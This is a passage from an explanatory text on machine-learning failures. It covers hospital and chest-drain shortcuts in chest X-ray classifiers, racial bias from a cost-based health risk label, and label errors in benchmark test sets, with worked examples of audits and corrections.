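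The same behaviour also raises the AUC. At the rates above, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the other images did. A rule that uses only the hospital ranks a pair correctly when the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and ranks at random when both are from the same hospital. Its AUC is (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.86, which agrees with the measured 0.861. In a test at a single hospital, the hospital is the same for every patient and cannot affect the ranking, so the AUC drops to what the network can achieve using information about the patient. In Indiana, the clues that separated NIH from Mount Sinai have no connection with disease. An image whose contrast happened to resemble Mount Sinai's could get a high score whatever the lungs looked like.

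Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but the rate at each hospital varied between sets. The column for the hospital alone is calculated from these rates with the formula above.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Pooled test | Indiana test |
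|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the networks did on the pooled test. Only the balanced set gave a pooled score close to the Indiana score. The Indiana scores also fell as the imbalance grew, but there were so few cases that their confidence intervals overlap. The evidence that imbalance made the networks worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that it inflated the pooled scores.

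Training and testing at a single hospital would not have solved the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

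### COVID-19 and chest drains

Two years later, developers trained COVID-19 detectors on an even more lopsided mixture. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so many developers took them from a public collection gathered largely from scientific publications, and added X-rays of uninfected patients from an archive such as the NIH's. All the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. In the formula, the odds of infection before looking at the lungs are infinite for one source and zero for the other, so a network that recognises the source needs no information about the lungs to label these images correctly.

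DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on a mixture of this kind, with 408 positive images. The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. The drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. They checked this in case the two test sets defined COVID-19 differently, since the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs.

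To find out which image features the networks relied on, researchers swapped the left-right markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images. A marker typical of the positive images' source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images' source lowered them. Both effects were larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

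DeGrave and colleagues then tried a training set whose positive and negative images both came from the same region of Spain. Performance on outside images still dropped by about as much. A shared region was not enough to remove the differences between the two groups, because the positives came from many hospitals during the pandemic and the negatives came from one hospital at an earlier time. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each test for a particular kind of shortcut. It found that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three was BIMCV, the project that supplied the Spanish positives. Combining a collection free of those two shortcuts with a different archive can still introduce others.

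Some shortcuts come from medical practice. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which is visible on the X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network trained on the NIH archive had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains but 0.770 on images without them, as cited in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026). Patients with drains have already been diagnosed. In an emergency department, the patients who need the classifier most have no drain yet, so a network that relies on drains may classify them as healthy. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, this shortcut could also go undetected in a test on another hospital's images.

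### Patients the archives represent poorly

A network can also fail for some patients without using any shortcut. If disease looks different in a small group of patients, training does little to improve how the network recognises it there, because the group contributes little to the average loss.

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often networks marked sick people as having "no finding". The networks were trained on three large American archives and on a combination of several sources. The error was more common for women, Black patients, people under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It was even more common in some groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as Hispanic women.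 When a system decides whose X-ray a doctor looks at first, this error is worse than a false alarm because it sends a sick person to the back of the queue.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) examined age and sex in three public archives: CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH and PadChest from Spain. The table gives each age group's share of the archive and the AUC of a network trained and tested on that archive, averaged over six labels.

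| Age | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 19% of images, AUC 0.597 | 32%, 0.851 | 6%, 0.682 |
| 40 to 64 | 49%, 0.883 | 56%, 0.938 | 31%, 0.966 |
| 65 and over | 32%, 0.746 | 12%, 0.612 | 63%, 0.824 |

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that performance closely follows representation. That fits CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, but not PadChest, where the network did much better on the middle age group even though a large majority of patients were over 65. It also did better on men than on women in PadChest (0.958 against 0.913), although 53% of the patients were women. Group size is probably only part of the explanation. Disease may be harder to see in some groups, and rare conditions provide few positive cases for training or testing. Adding more images of a group is a sensible remedy, but it may not be enough.

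### Newer networks and image-text models

Rafferty and Rajan also tested whether newer designs carry over better to other hospitals. They trained seven convolutional networks, the standard type for images, on each of four archives (the three above and MIMIC-CXR from Boston) and tested each network on all four. One network trained on PadChest had an AUC of 0.944 on held-out PadChest images, but 0.814 on ChestX-ray14, 0.646 on CheXpert and 0.578 on MIMIC-CXR. The thresholds for assigning labels carried over even less well. A network trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR, so it assigned nearly every label to nearly every image.

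No design was reliably better than the others. Some of the differences between them may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each network with only one random seed. Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole drop, because the archives also define and extract their labels differently. Two radiologists who checked samples from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert agreed with only 49 to 59% of the labels.

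All seven networks were convolutional. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, included a vision transformer, a newer design that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They trained three networks to identify which of the same four archives an image came from, rather than to detect disease, using 100,000 images from each archive. They cropped the images to the lungs and covered the top corners, where markers usually appear. The transformer had an average F1 score of 95.4% and the best convolutional network 99.3%, compared with 25% for chance. When the images showed only the heart, the lungs and the large vessels near them, the scores were still 91.6% and 99.0%.

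Cutting the images into patches and shuffling them hardly changed the convolutional network's score. Shuffling the individual pixels lowered it to about 60%, which suggests that much of the signature is in fine texture and the rest in overall brightness. The transformer recognised the source somewhat less well, but still easily well enough to use it as a shortcut.

Image-text models learn from X-rays and medical reports together, which might lead them to attend to what radiologists write about. Pedersen and colleagues studied one called MedCLIP. On pneumothorax, its AUC was 0.840 among images with drains and 0.812 among images without. This small gap is only weak evidence that the model ignores drains, because the sick and healthy patients in each comparison had the same recorded drain status. The drain therefore could not help to rank them, just as the hospital cannot help in a test at one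 hospital. Pedersen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which six models of this family did better on images with drains.

MedCLIP's image component in this study was a ResNet-50, a convolutional design from 2015, so the study tested a newer training method more than a newer architecture. None of these studies shows that a recent design removes the problem. This is expected because, in an unbalanced dataset, the shortcut lowers the training loss for any network that can detect it.

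### Checks before deployment

The easiest check is to train a network to identify each X-ray's source and to compare disease rates between sources. If the network succeeds and the rates differ, a disease classifier could use the source as a shortcut. The network will nearly always succeed, though, and its success doesn't show whether the disease classifier uses the shortcut. Comparing disease rates is more informative. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes free software that summarises a collection and selects images for a person to review, which can help to find such differences before training.

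An external test measures performance directly, but it can miss shortcuts that the hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, in both old and new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both sets of hospitals, a network could pass the external test partly by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

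Subgroup scores can reveal failures that an average hides, but only if someone has recorded the subgroups and each has enough cases. In one of Pedersen and colleagues' tests, a scanner had only four images with pneumothorax. An AUC computed within each subgroup also hides the effect of the feature that defines the subgroup, as in the drain example. Comparing false alarms and missed cases across subgroups at one fixed threshold shows that effect, and also shows whether a group's errors are mostly missed diagnoses.

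Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's answer. They revealed that the COVID-19 detectors used markers and image edges. However, a map that highlights the lungs doesn't show whether the network is responding to a patch of pneumonia or to the grain of a particular scanner. In Dack and Dai's experiment, the maps centred on the lungs even though the networks were identifying the archive each image came from.

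Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, try to make such maps more specific by comparing three networks. One is the network under audit, another predicts the suspected shortcut (for example, the patient's sex), and a reference network predicts the disease after training on balanced data. For each image, they divide the three maps into a grid and rank the squares by importance. They then remove from the first two rankings whatever the reference ranking can predict, and correlate what is left:

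ρ = corr(r_audited, r_shortcut)

A high ρ means that the audited network relies on the same parts of the image as the shortcut network, beyond what the disease itself would explain. Grouping images with similar patterns can help an auditor find where errors are most common. The method needs labels for the shortcut, and because it still compares locations, it can't distinguish two different clues in the same square.

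Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes, which are small linear classifiers, to successive stages of MedCLIP's image component. They left the component itself unchanged and trained each probe to predict the disease from the signals at its stage. They then tracked each probe's confidence, meaning how far its predicted probability was from 0.5. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, noise spread over the whole image had affected confidence at early stages, while a coloured square had affected it at late stages. Confidence for images with and without drains was similar through most of the network and diverged from the 13th block onwards, as one would expect from a localised object.

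This evidence is suggestive at best, because a probe shows what information a layer contains, and a classifier built on that layer may not use all of it. The drain labels were also unreliable. Software had produced them for patients without pneumothorax, and when the researchers looked at five of the images, three marked "no drain" showed a drain.

The most direct evidence comes from changing the suspected feature and leaving the rest of the image alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. If the network's output changes more than it does after a random edit, the network uses the feature, but this method can only test features that someone already suspects.

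### Balancing the sources

The simplest correction is to choose training images so that disease is equally common at every hospital. Knowing the hospital alone then doesn't help predict the label. When Zech and colleagues did this, the gap between the pooled and external scores nearly disappeared.

Balancing can waste a lot of data. To bring Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate down to the NIH's 1.2% while keeping all its other images, a developer would have to discard about 14,200 of its 14,515 pneumonia images. Importance weighting would keep them, but the effect of the weights can fade in large networks, as it did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Neither remedy works for the COVID-19 mixtures, in which one source had no negative images and the other had no positive ones. As with the lender, weighting can't make up for a kind of example that is missing from the data. The developer has to collect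 negative images from the hospitals that supplied the positive ones.

Balancing hospitals also leaves shortcuts within each hospital untouched, including the difference between Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department.

### Training on the worst group

Instead of changing the data, a developer can change what training minimises. Divide the examples into groups by label and shortcut, such as pneumonia at NIH, pneumonia at Mount Sinai, and the patients without pneumonia at each. Worst-group training then looks for the settings θ that make the largest group loss as small as possible:

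min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. A rule that predicts from the hospital does badly on pneumonia patients at NIH, and this objective counts their loss in full even if there are few of them. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high.

The usual test is Waterbirds, whose training set has 4,795 images. The background, land or water, matches the bird's habitat in about 95% of them, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary training gave about 97% accuracy on average but only 60% on the worst group. Worst-group training raised the worst group's accuracy to about 77%, and to about 85% when combined with a strong penalty on large parameter values. Without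 that penalty, worst-group training has the same weakness in large networks as importance weights, because the network can fit even the 56 exceptions. Adding the penalty to ordinary training lowered the worst group's accuracy to about 21%.

Another method takes less computation because it retrains only the network's last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way, then retrained its last layer on a small set in which all groups were the same size. Accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds rose from about 75% to 93%, while average accuracy fell from about 98% to 94%. (Their starting figure is higher than Sagawa and colleagues' 60% because the training details differed.) The result suggests that the earlier layers had learned to recognise both the bird and the background,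 and that the last layer had given the background too much weight. If so, a hospital might be able to correct a classifier it had bought using a modest number of its own images.

Results on medical images are less encouraging. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared eleven training methods on nine medical datasets, and those designed to reduce bias, including worst-group training, did not make results significantly fairer than ordinary training. These methods may look better on Waterbirds because it has one strong shortcut and labels showing exactly which images contain it. An X-ray can contain several possible shortcuts at once, such as a scanner's texture, a marker, a drain and signs of the patient's age. Without retraining the network, Achara and colleagues weaken its internal signals from shortcut regions and strengthen those from regions relevant to the task. They report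 that this generally reduced differences between subgroups on data that included CheXpert, skin lesions and Waterbirds.

Most of these corrections require someone to know the shortcut and label it. This is easy for the hospital, because the label comes with the file. It is much harder for drains, which someone has to find in each image, and harder still for a shortcut that nobody has noticed, like the reversed colours in Mount Sinai's emergency department.

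Some methods try to avoid needing group labels by giving extra weight to the examples that an ordinary network gets wrong. In the Waterbirds dataset, these are mostly birds on the unusual background. But in an archive where radiologists disagree with about half of the labels, many of these examples will be mislabelled, and the extra weight would train the network to reproduce the labelling errors.

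## A health-risk score trained on cost instead of illness

The labels in the X-ray archives were meant to record disease. Even accurate labels can mislead if they record something other than what the model's users want to know. Many American health systems have used a score trained on such labels to decide which patients to offer extra care.

The extra care comes from high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use software to predict who will need the most care in the coming year. They apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one of the most widely used tools.

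The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance. The software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to produce a score for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

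The hospital used the score to measure health needs, but the training label was each patient's total medical spending. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

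To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is a better measure of the disparity than of what a new score could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that the software would have had to predict.

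### How accurate costs understate illness

Medical spending depends on how ill people are and on how easily they can get care. Suppose that full treatment costs $2,000 a year for each chronic condition, and that Anna and Ben have the same four conditions. Anna lives near her clinic and keeps every appointment, so her care costs $8,000. Ben works shifts and has no car, so he misses a fifth of the care he needs and his costs are $6,400. Both figures are correct, but a programme that admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000 will take Anna and leave out Ben, who would qualify only if he developed a fifth condition.

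The model can learn this difference without data on race or means of transport, because last year's claims already show who used less care.

Let H be a patient's number of conditions, k the cost of fully treating one, and a the share of needed care that the patient receives. If spending is proportional to illness, it equals C = k·a·H, and a patient with predicted spending R has R / (k·a) conditions. Among patients with the same score, the number of conditions is therefore inversely proportional to the share of needed care they receive. On this rough model, the measured ratio of 4.8 to 3.8 would arise if Black patients' spending per condition were 79% of White patients', close to Ben's 80%.

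In the hospital's records, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach care, even with insurance, because of transport, work or childcare. They suggest that race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or patients' distrust of doctors. In one randomised trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

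### Why the usual checks found nothing wrong

As a prediction of spending, the score worked well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. In other words, expected cost was about the same for both groups at a given score, although expected illness was not:

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

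E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

A held-out test checks only the first line, because the held-out labels are costs too.

The shortfall in Black patients' care appears only when they are compared with equally ill White patients, so simple comparisons of overall figures would also have missed it. Black patients made up 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, and their average costs were higher than White patients' ($8,442 against $7,540). Both differences arose because Black patients were sicker, averaging 1.90 active conditions compared with 1.20.

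More data of the same kind would not have helped, because a million more patients like Anna and Ben would only make the estimates of $8,000 and $6,400 more precise. A more representative sample, which the lender and the X-ray developers needed, would not have helped either. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, trained care management models on a nationally representative survey and found that the models inherited the bias.

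More inputs can even make the ranking worse. A model given only the diagnoses predicts the same cost for Anna and Ben, about $7,200 if patients like them are equally common, and ranks them equally. Adding last year's spending makes the cost predictions more accurate but moves Ben below Anna. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reports a similar effect in simple and complex models trained on the synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues released in place of the confidential ones. When only a proxy label is available (a recorded quantity that stands in for the intended one), leaving out some predictors can improve both equity and accuracy in predicting the intended quantity.

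Doctors' judgement made little difference either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. A random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data, using the same method but a different label for each. The table describes the patients in the remaining third whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

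| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The researchers stress that all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, yet the share of Black patients among those selected nearly doubled depending on the label. The model trained on chronic conditions also selected a group with about 40% more of those conditions than the model trained on total cost. It captured less of total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, which care management is meant to prevent. A hospital that wanted to save money by preventing emergencies would therefore have had little reason to prefer total cost as the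 label.

The researchers contacted the software's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training procedure but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

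This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, since little else changed. It is weaker evidence about patients' care, because the test used existing records and the researchers still hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the product.

### Testing a label before deployment

A team could have found the problem without deploying the score. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that compares a model's actual target, the variable it predicts, with its ideal target, what its users need to know. The team first asks what decision the score will inform. For care management, the ideal target is a need for care that extra help could address. The team then looks for a measure of that need, such as diagnoses or blood tests, that doesn't come from the label.

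Next, the team calculates scores for past patients and sorts them into bands, such as percentiles. Within each band, it averages the independent measure separately for each group and compares the averages:

Δ(r) = E[H | R = r, group 1] − E[H | R = r, group 2]

If Δ is well above zero near the threshold for admission, people in group 1 have to be sicker than those in group 2 to get the same help. The team should calculate the statistical uncertainty in Δ, since there may be few patients near the threshold. The hospital in the original study had roughly 530 yearly records of Black patients above the automatic threshold, which was enough to detect a difference of one condition. If a team has no record of patients' race, it can estimate differences between groups from surnames and addresses, though these estimates are much less reliable for individuals.

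The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* also applies the idea to emergency departments. Most in the United States sort arriving patients with an index based partly on how many resources a nurse expects them to use. That expectation can vary with race and insurance for equally urgent cases. At one medical centre, doctors and nurses listed the conditions they most wanted to catch quickly, and researchers looked for them in the patients' records. The index caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients. The researchers compared missed cases instead of average need because an unnecessary first assessment does little harm, while a missed emergency can be fatal.

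### Whether recorded illness is a better label

The independent measure can have the same fault as the label, so a health label isn't automatically better than a cost label. Suppose Ben missed the appointment at which a doctor would have found his fourth condition. His record lists three conditions and Anna's lists four, so a count of recorded conditions puts him 25% below her, whereas spending put him only 20% below.

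*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. The model understates the true risk for every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, perhaps partly because they have less access to doctors. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* acknowledges that patients have to come in to get a diagnosis or even a blood pressure reading. It recommends comparing the score with as many different measures as possible, and it considers all of those used in the hospital study far less biased than cost.

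The problem does not undermine the study's main finding, because if doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the real difference at a given score was larger than one condition. But the retrained models may not have corrected enough of the bias, since they learned from counts of chronic conditions that may still have been too low for Black patients. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats some measurement bias as inevitable, and as especially harmful when it skews labels against a vulnerable group. On that view, a team should worry more about errors that vary with access to care than about errors that affect everyone equally.

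Another response is to model access to care explicitly. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argued for this in a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in a course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They recommend drawing a causal model of how ethnicity affects access and how access affects costs, then checking how much the conclusions depend on unobserved factors. In the example, dividing Ben's costs by 0.8 would recover his true need. But nobody can learn the 0.8 from cost records alone, and Kusner and Loftus acknowledge that data usually fit many causal models, so this approach also requires experiments or outside knowledge about illness or access.

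### Need, benefit and enrolment

Even a perfect measure of illness would not show who gains most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients benefit most. To check this, a hospital would need to know how each patient would fare with and without the extra care, but its records can contain only one of these outcomes. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes the general point that recorded labels are at best imperfect stand-ins for such hypothetical quantities. A randomised trial could estimate average benefits for different kinds of patient, but a new label chosen from existing records cannot.

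Health systems may also have several aims, such as better health and lower costs. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases where the predicted label leaves out factors that matter to decision-makers. The manufacturer's index combined health and cost, so it was in effect a compromise between these two aims.

A better label may still leave enrolment unequal. As *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* points out, patients have to be reachable, trust the health system and understand the offer before they can enrol. Ben could qualify under a new score and still miss the nurse's call during his shift. The paper recommends checking the label before deployment and regularly reporting enrolment against clinical need afterwards.

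### A 2025 audit of a score that doesn't use cost

UC Davis Health in California built a score to predict unplanned hospital stays and emergency visits, rather than spending, over the next 12 months. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues audited it using records of 114,311 patients in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025). The score overstated risk for everyone, because the developers had trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without such a stay or visit. It overstated risk less for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients, so it ranked Black and Hispanic patients too low. Among patients with the same predicted risk, the odds of a hospital stay were roughly 14% higher for Black patients than for White patients. The score also ranked people from the least healthy neighbourhoods too low.

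Other measures gave different results. Among patients who later had an unplanned hospital stay, the score identified 51% of Black patients, 39% of White patients and 35% of Hispanic patients at the threshold staff used for outreach. More Black patients were at high risk, so more of them were above the threshold even though the score ranked them too low. The health system kept the threshold, trained its outreach staff and had them try to reach patients at different times.

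These results compare the score with the events it was trained to predict, so they show errors in predicting hospital use but not whether hospital use is a good measure of need. The health system had chosen that outcome in advance because it wanted to reduce unplanned visits. Patients who avoid hospital because of cost or distrust would look healthy in both the predictions and the outcomes.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric called AEquity that uses learning curves to find bias in health datasets before developers build models from them. These curves show how readily a model learns a label for each group as the amount of data grows. They could warn a team that a label behaves differently across groups, but a model can learn a label that understates need as easily as an accurate one. Someone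 would still have to compare the UC Davis score with diagnoses, blood tests or other evidence of illness to find out whether it understates need.

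## Wrong labels in the tests used to rank models

The hospital's cost figures were accurate but measured the wrong thing. Other labels are mistakes, and they occur in test sets as well as training sets. A wrong label in a test set makes a correct answer count as wrong or a wrong answer count as right, so it misinforms anyone using the test to choose between models.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets for wrong labels, six of images, three of text and one of sound clips. The datasets were labelled in different ways, each of which can produce errors. In QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles, the label is whatever an online game told the player to draw, even if the player drew something else. In a set of film reviews from IMDB, the label comes from the reviewer's score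 out of ten, so a glowing review with a low score counts as negative.

Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers first used a method called confident learning to find the suspicious ones.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a procedure that works with any model that outputs probabilities. The developer splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and uses it to predict labels for the fourth. Repeating this for each part gives every example a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Otherwise, a large network could memorise a wrong label and repeat it with confidence.

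Suppose the data are ten pictures of wolves and huskies, and the predictions are as follows.

| Picture | Given label | P(wolf) | P(husky) | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wolf | 0.95 | 0.05 | Wolf |
| 2 | Wolf | 0.90 | 0.10 | Wolf |
| 3 | Wolf | 0.85 | 0.15 | Wolf |
| 4 | Wolf | 0.80 | 0.20 | Wolf |
| 5 | Wolf | 0.10 | 0.90 | Husky |
| 6 | Husky | 0.05 | 0.95 | Husky |
| 7 | Husky | 0.10 | 0.90 | Husky |
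| 8 | Husky | 0.20 | 0.80 | Husky |
| 9 | Husky | 0.55 | 0.45 | Unclear |
| 10 | Husky | 0.85 | 0.15 | Wolf |

The last column depends on a threshold for each class. The threshold is the average probability the model gives to that class among the examples labelled with it. For wolves, it is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.10, or 0.72. For huskies, it is 0.65. A picture counts as a likely wolf if its wolf probability is at least 0.72, and as a likely husky if its husky probability is at least 0.65. If a picture meets both thresholds, it counts as the class with the higher probability.

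Picture 9 passes neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count. A simpler rule that always chose the more probable class would have labeled it a wolf. Separate thresholds also help when a model is consistently overconfident about one class, because the overconfidence raises that class's threshold too.

The next step is to count given labels against likely ones.

| | Likely wolf | Likely husky |
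|---|---|---|
| Given "wolf" | 4 | 1 |
| Given "husky" | 1 | 3 |

To account for the missing picture, the method scales up the second row so that it sums to five, which gives 1.25 and 3.75. The estimated number of label errors is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 out of ten, or 22.5%. The developer can remove pictures 5 and 10 and give the remaining pictures in each class slightly more weight to compensate, or ask a person to look at the two pictures.

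Picture 10 may be a wolf that someone carelessly labelled a husky, or it may be a husky with an unusual grey coat. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so it is safer to look at the picture.

### What people found when they looked

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller sent the suspicious examples to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Five workers saw each example and decided whether it matched the given label, the label the model predicted, both or neither. The researchers counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. They checked random samples of the suspicious examples from the two largest datasets and every suspicious example from the other eight, at a total cost of $1,623.

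| Dataset | Errors confirmed, out of examples checked | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 15 of 100 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 54 of 275 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 585 of 2,235 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 458 of 2,360 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 2,916 of 5,440 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 1,870 of 2,500 | 10.12% |
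| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 82 of 93 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 725 of 1,310 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews (product reviews) | 732 of 1,000 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 275 of 307 | 1.35% |

The average error rate was 3.3%. The workers confirmed only about half of the suspected errors, and the proportion varied widely. On CIFAR-10, a developer who deleted every suspicious image would have removed four correctly labeled images for each mislabeled one.

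These rates leave out errors among the examples that looked fine. To estimate how many there were in ImageNet, experts reviewed 1,934 images, spending an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They found errors in 41% of the suspicious images and 16% of the others. Since nearly nine tenths of the images had not looked suspicious, Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true error rate in ImageNet is closer to 20%.

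However, most of the extra errors were images that showed things from both of the categories on offer or from neither. Only 3.2% of the unsuspicious images had one clearly better label. If only those errors count, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 5% for the whole set. The relevant figure depends on how the test is scored. Suppose a photograph of a dog with a ball is labelled "ball". The answer "dog" is also correct, but a model that gives it loses a mark if the test accepts only one answer.

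### Did the corrections change the ranking?

The researchers scored 34 trained models on ImageNet before and after correcting the labels, and the overall ranking hardly changed. It changed greatly when they scored the models only on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a new label.

| Model | Agrees with the original, wrong label | Agrees with the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% (1st of 34) | 66.3% (29th) |
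| ResNet-50 | 13.5% (20th) | 73.7% (2nd) |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% (34th) | 82.4% (1st) |

NASNet, a large network, repeated the annotators' mistakes three times as often as the small ResNet-18. It could not have memorised them, because it had not trained on the test images. One explanation is that annotators made similar mistakes in the training set and the larger network learned the pattern. Another is that engineers chose newer network designs by their scores on the flawed test. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

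Size probably explains less than the table suggests. The twelve best models on the corrected labels all came from the PyTorch software library, while NASNet came from Keras. ResNet-50 ranked second in its PyTorch version and 28th in its Keras version. The subset also included only images for which people accepted a label proposed by a ResNet-50, which may have favoured similar networks. A second test on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result, but it used only 18 images.

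Northcutt and colleagues estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on ImageNet as a whole if the share of such mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%. The 9% figure seems too low. ResNet-18 led by 8.7 percentage points on the corrected images, so the two models would tie at 9% only if ResNet-50 led by less than one point on the other 91%. ResNet-50 is normally about six points more accurate on ImageNet, and with a lead that size the tie would come at about 41%. Wrong labels can change which model looks best, but in a test like ImageNet they would have to be far more common than they are.

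### Errors that cancel out and errors that a network learns

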